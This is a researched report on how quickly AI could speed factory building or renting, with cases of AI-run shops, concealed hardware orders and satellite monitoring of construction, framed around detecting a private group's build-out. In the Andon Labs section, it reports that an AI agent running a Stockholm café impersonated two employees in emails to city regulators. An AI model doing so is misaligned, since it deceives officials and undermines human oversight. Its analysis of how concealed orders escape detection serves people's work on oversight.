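Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day trial in August 2025 in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert, tried to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. The organisers split them at random into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other had only the internet. The teams first drove the robot with the maker's controller. They then connected laptops to its camera and its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and wrote a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball on its own.

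The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

Most of the advantage of using Claude came in connecting the laptop to the robot. There were several ways to do it, and the team without Claude followed incorrect online advice, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers then gave it a hint. Once connected, that team wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that two teams on one day are a tiny sample. Its staff also use Claude every day, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would slow other people.

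In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks ten months later with no human team. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the tasks in three trials, while a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands.

| Tasks | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | under 10 minutes |
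| All five timed tasks | not finished | 264 minutes | about 12 minutes |

The newer model still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind it and knocked the ball towards the start, but controlled the push poorly. People steering the robot by hand had learned to notice when the ball went off course and adjust. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot itself was capable of the task.

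A nineteenfold gain over people who had never used the robot overstates what a factory would save, because its engineers would already know their equipment. The speed of change matters more than the size of the gain. In August 2025 the best Claude model could not do these tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later its successor did in minutes what had taken people hours, though Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its robotics. Estimates of what AI can't do with machines may therefore soon be out of date.

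Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial with a less encouraging result. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked without guidance through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

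With only nine successes in all, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the range of uncertainty, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. People with AI got further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Yet by the end they were less convinced than at the start that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

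The two trials probably had different results because they tested different kinds of work. Connecting a laptop to a robot is nearly done once a person has the right information. Laboratory work also takes practised hands and days of care, and one mistake can ruin all the work before it. Building and equipping a factory involves both kinds of work.

Neither trial tested anything close to the constant AI direction that Forethought guesses could raise workers' output tenfold. The laboratory novices got help only when they asked for it, about 23 times a day on average, and two in five never sent the AI a picture. Better models, trained workers and constant supervision might all raise the gain, but no trial has yet measured by how much.

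### Directing people and stock

A factory project also needs someone to hire staff, sign contracts and order supplies. The start-up Andon Labs studies whether AI can do this work. It hands small businesses to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as email, a browser and a company card.

In 2025 a version of Claude ran a snack shop in Anthropic's office, its first test with real customers. The agent made so many mistakes that Anthropic said it would not hire the agent for the job. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. By December, when Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on the second phase, the shop had newer models and better stock records, and weeks with a loss had become rare. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its promised waits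 grew longer, but both became realistic. The agent could still be naive. When a member of staff proposed fixing the price of onions months ahead, it was ready to agree until somebody pointed out that American law bans such contracts. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a business there, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, blooloop reports.

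Five months after the project became public, the balance had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who found few useful goods and no other customers. Five months' rent would come to $37,500, which would be most of the loss if the budget covers the lease. Luna has also needed a lot of correction. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

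A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. It also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, Andon Labs admits in a post quoted by Willison (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café's income in its first two weeks was 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700. During those two weeks, the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

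Andon Labs did not time a human manager doing the same jobs, so these cases do not show how many weeks AI saves. They do show that an agent can already do much of the office work that comes before opening day, including permits and hiring. The stakes were low, though. A wrong order for eggs costs a few dollars, while the wrong machine tool could delay a factory by several months. A permit office that caught an applicant impersonating people would also have good reason to slow down.

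All these businesses also depend on people for physical tasks, as Fortune (2026) notes of Andon Labs' shops and cafés. A clerk at the San Francisco shop told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" beside an AI with a checklist. A group that put AI in charge of a business would therefore still have staff who could tell outsiders about it.

### Design, laboratories and production lines

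Engineers began using AI for design long before AI could run a shop. The best-known case is chip layout. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a machine-learning system could place the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, work that had taken engineers months. Other researchers who rebuilt the method found that older software often did as well or better. Google replied that these researchers had skipped the system's preliminary training and given it too little computing power. The argument ran for years even though both sides could run the programs. A new factory layout would be harder to judge, because nobody can be sure it works until the machines are running.

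For buildings and infrastructure, the evidence consists mainly of companies' own accounts. McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the AEC industry*, on architecture, engineering and construction, says that early adopters report productivity gains in design, modelling and checks on whether a plan can be built, but it gives no measured time savings. Its main example is a hypothetical case in which pipes arrive on site and no longer fit. AI agents compare a photograph with the drawings, the schedule and the stock records, and managers have a choice of solutions within hours, where collecting the same information used to take days. This is plausible, but McKinsey sells advice on such changes, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

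Even so, McKinsey expects the speed of on-site work to limit how much of this gain turns into finished buildings. Construction has been slow to adopt better methods, and its output per worker rose by only 0.4% a year between 2000 and 2022, compared with 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey thinks large-scale use of robots for moving heavy materials, welding and plumbing on building sites could be a decade away.

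Automated laboratories go further than design software because robots also carry out the experiments. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days of nearly continuous work. Chemists elsewhere re-examined its data and disputed that any of the materials was new. The robots handled powders and furnaces day and night, but the problem was in identifying what they had made, which the laboratory had also automated. A group hoping to invent better batteries or magnets this way could run many more experiments without learning much faster if it could not trust the analysis.

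Companies have put a few AI-controlled robots, such as AgiBot's, on production lines, but the published figures do not show how much more a line produced with them or how much sooner it opened. Binder gives a reason to expect faster set-up. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. AI systems with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. If they become reliable enough for factory work, a company could move a robot to a new job without reprogramming it by hand, which would shorten commissioning, the stage when engineers install, connect and adjust the machines.

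### How a gain at one step shrinks

Software provides the best data on how a whole project changes when AI speeds up one part of it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched similar developers and compared their work as they took up AI tools. They measured coding activity by commits, the batches of changes that a programmer saves to a project.

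Developers' commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The gains were smaller closer to the finished product. With agents that work alone, developers started or worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total use.

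Their explanation is that people remain the weak link, because somebody still has to test the code, review it and decide to publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI effort without extra human effort would achieve nothing, and at high values AI could do nearly everything alone. Economists often write the relationship as

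*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, all starting at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, while the equal weights are only an illustration. If AI effort doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI effort grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and further increases in AI effort would add almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti's model of a whole economy has the same feature.

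Physical projects probably have more steps that AI can't perform than software projects do, since a developer can publish an app without waiting for a transformer or a building permit. But use of new apps stayed flat partly because customers have little spare time, and a group making robots or drones for its own purposes would not need customers. The human bottleneck may also ease as AI takes over testing and review, which the three generations of tools in the data had not yet done.

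### A 24-month factory

Suppose a new factory takes 24 months from the first drawing to regular production, with each stage starting when the previous one ends. Suppose also that AI makes design ten times as fast and halves commissioning time, but doesn't speed up permits, construction or deliveries. These figures are invented, though a new plant does take two years or more in most Western countries.

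| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 months | 0.5 months |
| Permits | 4 months | 4 months |
| Construction and equipment delivery | 11 months | 11 months |
| Commissioning | 4 months | 2 months |
| Total | 24 months | 17.5 months |

The project takes 27% less time, even though design became ten times as fast. Making design instant would save only another two weeks. If commissioning also took no time, the project would still last 15 months because of permits, construction and deliveries. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law: however fast some steps become, the total time can't fall below what the remaining steps take.

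Neither gain was measured on a factory project. Halving the commissioning time resembles what the team with Claude achieved on the robot dog in 2025, but a production line has far more parts to connect, and its engineers also have to make it run reliably. Tenfold faster design is a much larger gain than any the construction industry has measured. The example therefore assumes more than current AI has been shown to do, though perhaps not more than an advantaged group's AI could do in a few years.

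Real projects also overlap their stages, which reduces the saving. Suppose the permit office needs only an outline, which designers finish after two of their five months. They do the rest of the design work while officials consider the application, and the project takes 21 months without AI. With AI, the outline is ready in about a week, permits still take four months, and the project takes 17.2 months, a saving of 18%. AI saves less time for companies that already overlap stages, as Crusoe did when it ordered turbines before applying for its air permit.

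AI saves a larger share of the project time in converting an existing plant than in building a new one, as the estimates for the robot factory suggested. If a retrofit needs the same five months of design and four of commissioning, but only one month for permits and four for new machinery, it takes 14 months without AI and 7.5 with it. The saving is still 6.5 months, but that is 46% of the project. A group with an AI advantage would therefore have more reason than an ordinary company to look for an existing building.

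### What more capable AI might shorten

Officials decide on permits, and AI can already prepare the applications, as it did for the Stockholm café. Better systems could avoid the errors that get applications returned. They could also search thousands of sites for one whose existing permits cover the planned use, so that no new permit is needed. But the law sets the length of public notice periods. If every company could write applications easily, permit offices might also receive many more of them and fall further behind.

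AI can't move a buyer up the queue for equipment, but it could redesign a plant around equipment that is in stock, much as Anduril designed the Fury around an existing engine. This may be the largest time saving AI could offer at the delivery stage, but no trial has tested it. An AI-advantaged group could also lend its AI to suppliers to speed up their work, but that would show outsiders how capable its systems were and give away part of its lead.

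Better planning can't remove every delay in construction. Builders usually judge the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. They can use faster-setting mixes or parts cast elsewhere, and AI could schedule other work around the delay, but builders already do some of this. The need for workers on site is a different kind of limit, since robots might one day replace them. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because people have handled radioactive material and built undersea structures by remote control for decades. If he is right, McKinsey's estimate of a decade could be much too long, but the group would still need enough robots to staff a building site.

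Commissioning looks easiest to shorten, because much of it is connecting equipment, finding faults and changing software, and Claude improved quickly at this work between 2025 and 2026. Testing for wear is harder to speed up. To learn whether a gearbox lasts 10,000 hours, an engineer can run many gearboxes at once or run them under heavier loads, but must still run some for a long time. Tesla's long timetable for Optimus probably reflects this.

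Binder considers delays like these unimportant in the long run, because a few more years before human-level AI spreads through the economy are minor compared with the uncertainty over whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a fair point about whether an industrial explosion will happen, but those few years would be most of the time people have to notice a private build-out and respond to it.

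## Renting or buying existing factories: the case record

A group could avoid much of the wait for permits, buildings and power by using an existing factory. Electronics brands and drug companies routinely do this by paying contract manufacturers. Ordinary cases show how much time this saves. In a few other cases, the customer apparently hid its identity or purpose, and these show who found out and how late.

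### From design files to volume production

The customer sends the manufacturer its design files, which include drawings, a list of every part and the tests that a finished unit must pass. The manufacturer quotes a price per unit and a start date. If the customer accepts, the manufacturer makes or buys the tooling, which is the moulds, dies and fixtures that only this product needs. It then makes samples for the customer to test, and most designs need changes at this stage. A pilot run of perhaps a few hundred units checks that the production line works. Volume production follows, increasing gradually as it would in a company's own plant.

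Getting a product made in an existing factory can take months or years. For a new electronic device, moulds usually take one to three months and each round of samples several weeks, so volume production often starts six months to a year after the prototype is finished. An advanced chip spends roughly three to five months in the plant because each wafer (the silicon disc that carries the chips) goes through hundreds of steps. Packaging and testing add several weeks, and a serious design mistake means starting again. Drugs usually take longer, commonly a year or two, because the owner has to teach the manufacturer its process, make test batches and persuade regulators to approve the new site.

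Apple had no phone factory when it announced the first iPhone in January 2007. Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, assembled the phone in China. The phone went on sale at the end of June, and Apple sold a million in 74 days, or about 13,500 a day. But Apple's engineers had already spent more than two years on the design, so most of the project came before assembly.

Moderna had never sold a product when it hired Lonza, a Swiss drug manufacturer, in May 2020 to make its COVID-19 vaccine. The two firms planned their first batches for July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Governments paid for much of the work and regulators moved at emergency speed, so this is close to a best case for a company using another firm's factories.

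AI companies already order hardware in this way. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom, an American chip company, announced a plan to install 10 gigawatts of AI chips designed by OpenAI. They had been working together for about 18 months, and expected to install the first chips in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. So even a very rich customer with advanced AI of its own expected to wait more than two years from the start of the work to the first installation.

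### Which delays remain

Renting and buying remove different delays:

| Delay for a new plant | With a contract manufacturer | After buying a working plant |
|---|---|---|
| Land, building and power | None | None, once the sale closes |
| Hiring and training | The manufacturer supplies the workers | The workers come with the plant if they stay |
| Tooling and samples | Remains | Remains |
| Parts and materials | Remains, though a large manufacturer may get better terms | Remains |
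| Room in the schedule | The customer waits behind earlier orders or pays more | The new owner must finish or cancel old customers' orders |
| Certification | Remains | Remains, and some licences do not pass to a new owner |

Renting saves the most time when the new product resembles what the factory already makes. An electronics assembler could probably start making a small unarmed drone within a few months. A humanoid robot would need a new line, so the 11 to 22 months for a converted plant is a better guide for a group that wanted 100,000 a year. If the group rented, it would not have to buy the plant, but it would still need a million reducers a year.

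AI could compare quotations from hundreds of manufacturers overnight, but a wafer takes the same number of weeks however good its designer is.

### The Sophgo chips in Huawei's processors

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has been on the US Entity List since 2019. Firms need a licence to supply American goods or technology to any organisation on the list. The rules also cover many foreign goods that depend on American technology, so they apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

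In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that reportedly matched it, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TSMC told the US government in October 2024 and stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to NTD's *US Blacklists Companies, Tightens Export Rules to Prevent Diversion of Chips* (2025), even though Sophgo was not on any US restricted list at the time (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*).

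Sophgo denied ever having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to Data Center Dynamics. The US government added Sophgo and related companies to the Entity List in January 2025. The reasons given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) include "a risk of diversion to Huawei", which is weaker than a finding that Sophgo passed the chips on. *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (Freifeld, 2025) describes the chip's use in Huawei's processor as illegal but does not establish who arranged it.

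Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei used shell companies to obtain as many as two million chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package. The article dates the purchases to 2024. An advanced chip takes months to make, and Huawei then had to build it into a processor, so at least half a year probably passed between the first order and the discovery.

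TSMC had the chip's design files and apparently still took the order at face value. The discovery came from a firm that could obtain the finished processor and open it. Outside observers could not count on getting a robot or drone to examine if a group kept its machines for its own use.

The US government responded by adding checks on the chips themselves. In a January 2025 release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a system in which manufacturers report more about newer customers and an approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors on the final chip. The transistor count would still work if a customer gave a false company name.

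### The Malaysian workshop and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's atomic bomb, admitted on television in February 2004 that he had secretly helped North Korea, Libya and Iran work towards nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* describes a network that probably spanned about six countries. One supplier was Scomi Precision Engineering, a machine shop in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff.

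The fullest account is the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). The police found that B. S. A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman close to Khan, had offered the workshop a single order, worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time), that looked like it was for the oil and gas industry. The parts were for Libya's uranium-enrichment programme.

| Date | Event |
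|---|---|
| December 2001 | The workshop becomes a subsidiary of Scomi Group, a petroleum services company |
| April 2002 | A technical consultant whom Tahir recommended starts work there |
| December 2002 | The first of four shipments leaves for Dubai |
| August 2003 | The last shipment leaves |
| 4 October 2003 | Officials search a ship in Taranto, Italy, and seize five containers bound for Libya |
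| 10 November 2003 | American and British intelligence officers ask the Malaysian police for help |

The first shipment left about eight months after the consultant arrived, and the seizure came ten months later. The police also found a delivery note dated August 2002, which may record an earlier consignment or have the wrong year. By the time of the search, the workshop had finished the whole order.

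This was only partly a case of renting. The workshop had no production facility until 2001, and the consultant imported and installed machines for the work. The project was closer to a small retrofit that used the workshop's name and workforce, which may be why the first shipment took eight months.

Nobody at the workshop raised an alarm, according to the police. Malaysia's nuclear licensing experts looked at photographs of the seized parts and could not say with confidence what they were for, since other industries used similar ones. They told the police that nobody could have judged the parts without knowing about the network. American intelligence had pieced the network together over several years. It tracked a shipment from the factory through Dubai to the ship, CNN (2004) reported. An inspector who visited only the workshop would probably have found nothing wrong.

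It is less certain that the company knew nothing. President George W. Bush called its parent company a legitimate firm that a front company had deceived, but South China Morning Post's *A nuclear conflict in the making?* cites a New York Times report that the parts were highly specialised. Malaysia's prime minister called the parts "generic", and his son was the parent company's biggest shareholder, according to Dawn. The United States sanctioned the parent company's chief executive in 2009 and lifted the sanctions in 2011.

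The network served Libya badly in some ways. According to Tahir, Libya paid one middleman for materials he never delivered, and it could hardly sue because it was buying covertly. Libya was also setting up its own workshop to make parts it could not get abroad. Tahir claimed that he still got another consignment through to Libya two weeks after the seizure.

The Sophgo and Khan cases are public because somebody discovered them, so we can't infer from them how many concealed orders succeed. Their customers, a huge company and a government respectively, also had far more backing than a small private group would have. But the cases do show that a capable manufacturer can work for months without learning, or without asking, who its goods are for.

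### Suppliers that answer to governments

Manufacturers have commercial reasons not to scrutinize a good customer. Between November 2020 and July 2022, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, sent about $126 million worth of equipment through South Korea to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer. The US added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020. Applied Materials argued that final assembly in South Korea had taken the machines outside American rules. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that US officials rejected this argument and pointed to internal messages about losing SMIC to competitors. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the goods.

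The German firm Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of phone sensors and software over four years without the required licence. It reported itself and received a $36 million penalty, half the value of the goods, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Neither company's customer was hidden, yet the penalties came about three and a half years after Applied Materials' last shipment and 21 months after Bosch's.

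Penalties on that timescale might make other suppliers more careful, but they would come too late to stop a group that needed one large batch of hardware. Checks before production would do more to stop such a group. A government can also act much faster once it has identified the buyer. The rule against Sophgo took effect on the day of publication, because rules on foreign affairs are exempt from the usual public notice, and it required officials to presume against granting any licence. This single rule could cut Sophgo off from every supplier that used the relevant American technology.

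That power covers exports and the movement of American goods abroad. It would not apply to an American AI company's order from an American factory, so officials would need another legal basis to intervene.

### Buying the manufacturer

A group that buys a manufacturer gets its machines, workers, suppliers and customers, and no longer needs an outside firm's consent for each order. The purchase takes time. In the United States, the parties to a large takeover must notify the antitrust authorities and usually wait at least 30 days, and a sale with several bidders may take much longer. The new owner then has to change what the plant makes. Tesla agreed to buy its Fremont plant in May 2010, just after the previous owners stopped making cars there, and delivered its first Model S cars in June 2012. Tesla spent part of those two years finishing the car's design.

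Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has the most ambitious plan to combine AI with bought factories. In late 2025 he became joint chief executive of Prometheus, a start-up that builds AI for engineering and manufacturing. In February 2026, people close to the venture described talks about a separate holding company that would buy manufacturers, according to a Financial Times report relayed in El Cronista's *Jeff Bezos redobla su apuesta en IA*. The planners had approached the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the head of JPMorgan.

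A month later the Wall Street Journal put the target at $100 billion. The fund would buy companies in sectors including chip manufacturing, defence and aerospace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Jeff Bezos raising $100 billion to bring AI to factories?* (2026). Το Βήμα's *Τζεφ Μπέζος* (2026) reports that the talks were at an early stage, and Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026) reports that Bezos's spokesperson had not immediately replied to questions. Axios (2026) noted that only SoftBank's Vision Fund had ever raised a comparable sum privately, and that the Vision Fund had relied heavily on Middle Eastern governments.

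Bezos has confirmed much less than this. In a June 2026 interview with CNBC (2026), he and his partner Vik Bajaj announced a $12 billion funding round for Prometheus itself, which valued the company at about $41 billion. *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that most of that money will go on computing. *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two men declined to discuss the $100 billion fund. Bezos did say that Prometheus might buy parts of companies that could use its technology, according to The State of AI, a secondary source.

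He was a little more definite at a conference in California on 17 November. *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports him saying that Prometheus would invest in some of the firms that use its tools, and would work with thousands of outside companies because manufacturing was too large to keep closed. The confirmed plan is therefore to take stakes in customers, while the fund that would buy whole manufacturers has only been reported in the press. None of these accounts names a manufacturer that Prometheus or the fund has bought, but Prometheus leased a factory building of about 9,300 square metres in Oakland, California, in August.

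Bezos also said that Prometheus's system can design some products, such as valves and radio equipment, in 12 hours, a job that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. His rocket company, Blue Origin, is testing the system on two projects. No outsider has published a check of the claim, and Prometheus has given no release date. If the claim is true, design would take up very little of a project's schedule, and owning a factory that could try the designs immediately would be worth more.

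Another reason to buy a factory is to get its production data. Most details of how firms cast an engine part or machine a valve are not on the internet, and Bezos advised companies with unique data to guard it closely. Axios reports that the companies the fund bought would feed their data to Prometheus. An AI company that only rents a factory's time receives finished goods, and most of what the workers learn stays with the manufacturer.

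Prometheus looks like a commercial venture, and nothing in these reports suggests any aim beyond profit. Its plan still helps show how much money buying factories on a large scale would take and how visible it would be. Even $100 billion would equal only about 2% of the physical capital in US manufacturing, though buyout funds usually borrow to buy more. Two newspapers learned the outline of the plan before investors had committed their money, because raising that much means talking to many people. An AI company that paid from its own revenue would need fewer such conversations, but the sellers, their bankers and the antitrust authorities would still know.

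### What the customer depends on

Renting is probably the fastest way for a private group to get goods in volume, but it is also the easiest for somebody else to stop. Neighbours who objected to xAI's turbines had to go to court, and the turbines kept running, whereas TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo by its own decision, before the US government had restricted Sophgo. A group cut off this way would need another manufacturer to repeat the tooling, samples and pilot run, which could take up most of the time that renting had saved.

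Manufacturers can also depend on their customers. A manufacturer that relied on one customer as heavily as Solaris relied on xAI might hesitate to ask awkward questions or refuse an order. An AI company with enormous revenue could become that important to many small firms. It would have less influence over TSMC, whose capacity other rich customers also want.

The manufacturer's government can also block a sale. Chinese firms make nearly all humanoid robots, so an American group that wanted them quickly would probably have to order from China. The Chinese authorities could then learn how many it was buying and stop the deliveries, and American officials could stop them at the border. A group that hoped to take power in Washington would therefore need both governments to let the robots through.

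Any company can order computers, warehouse robots, vehicles or unarmed drones, and large orders are normal business. But a company that makes military equipment in the United States must register with the State Department even if it exports nothing, and it usually sells to governments. Renting could therefore give a group most of what it needed for economic power fairly quickly, while the arms for a coup would still be hard to get.

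This distinction is less clear for robots, because their owner can change the software after delivery. A manufacturer could inspect every robot it made for an AI company and correctly conclude that they were ordinary warehouse machines, but the company could later reprogram them for another use.

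## What satellite images reveal about construction

A group that builds its own plant has no outside manufacturer to report it, but it still has to put up a building, and anyone can buy satellite images of the site. Construction is hard to miss once an observer looks in the right place. Heat or turning fans often show that a finished plant is running, but its purpose is rarely visible from above.

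### Optical, radar and thermal images

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like ordinary photographs and cannot show what is under clouds or a roof, or what happens in the dark. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, which works at night and in nearly any weather. Radar is good at detecting metal structures and disturbed ground, but its images take training to read. Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off. The detail in any image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers.

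| Type | Free images | Sharpest commercial satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | 10 m, about every 5 days | about 30 cm, taken to order |
| Radar | about 20 m, every 6 to 12 days | 25 to 50 cm, taken to order |
| Thermal | about 100 m, every 8 days | 3.5 m, from a satellite launched in March 2026 |

Free optical satellite images are good enough to reveal large construction projects. At 10 metres per pixel, a hall 300 metres long spans 30 pixels, while a car is smaller than one pixel. A satellite that passes every five days photographs a site about 36 times in six months, which is roughly the shortest time anyone takes to build a factory.

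Finding an unknown site is much harder than watching a known one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained image analyst, describes optical images as poorly suited to the search because large industrial buildings look alike. According to the study, commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, a single pass over the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million, which a government could afford but a research group could not. Software could search the free images instead, but the study describes automatic detection of data centres as mostly a concept so far. Rivals of an AI-advantaged group might develop it sooner by using their own AI.

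### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for measuring a plant from above. It learns of most data centres from news reports, company statements and existing databases. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched free satellite images of Madison County, found a large patch of cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's.

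Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Once Epoch AI has the location, it uses older images to work out when the land was cleared, when the roofs went on and when construction ended. It then counts and measures the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the site can use.

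Epoch AI uses the number and width of a cooling unit's fans and the space the unit takes up to estimate how much heat it can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

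The next steps turn cooling into computing:

*power for computers* = *cooling per unit* × *number of units* ÷ *cooling overhead*

*number of chips* = *power for computers* ÷ (*power per chip* × 1.74)

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the factor of 1.74 accounts for the other electronics in a server room. A site with 100 MW for its computers could therefore run about 57,000 chips that draw a kilowatt each. Images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner bought about three months before the building opened. Its last step therefore depends on sales data.

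Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figures it had for comparison, though it had tuned the model on some of the same data. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true figure would usually be between about 70 and 140 MW.

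Misidentified equipment can produce much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method does not work on Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside, even though a building of that design can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### How much of the world's AI computing observers can find

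In November 2025 Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to its *AI data centers*. Its estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

Most of the half that Epoch AI misses is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and data centres under 100 MW could add up to a lot. It can estimate its coverage only because it also estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold. No comparable public count exists for small drones or robot parts, so someone tracking those factories could not estimate what share they had missed.

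### Checking what a builder claims

Satellite images are most useful for testing specific claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the steel was still only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but the April announcement gave December 2026 for the first phase. Tom's Hardware reported that images suggested 350 MW of cooling at xAI's Colossus 2, against a claimed gigawatt.

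The same study shows how little an early image reveals. Five months before Khazna announced the project, the Ajman site had two fenced yards and some white storage units, and nobody could have known from these that a data centre was coming.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because outsiders have little access to it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first working building to 11 June 2025, 20 months later. The signs that the building was working included parked cars, water vapour over the cooling towers, and coloured smears caused by turning fans. The smears appear because a satellite camera records each colour a fraction of a second apart, and the blades move in between. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it,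 so Epoch AI did not count it as running until May.

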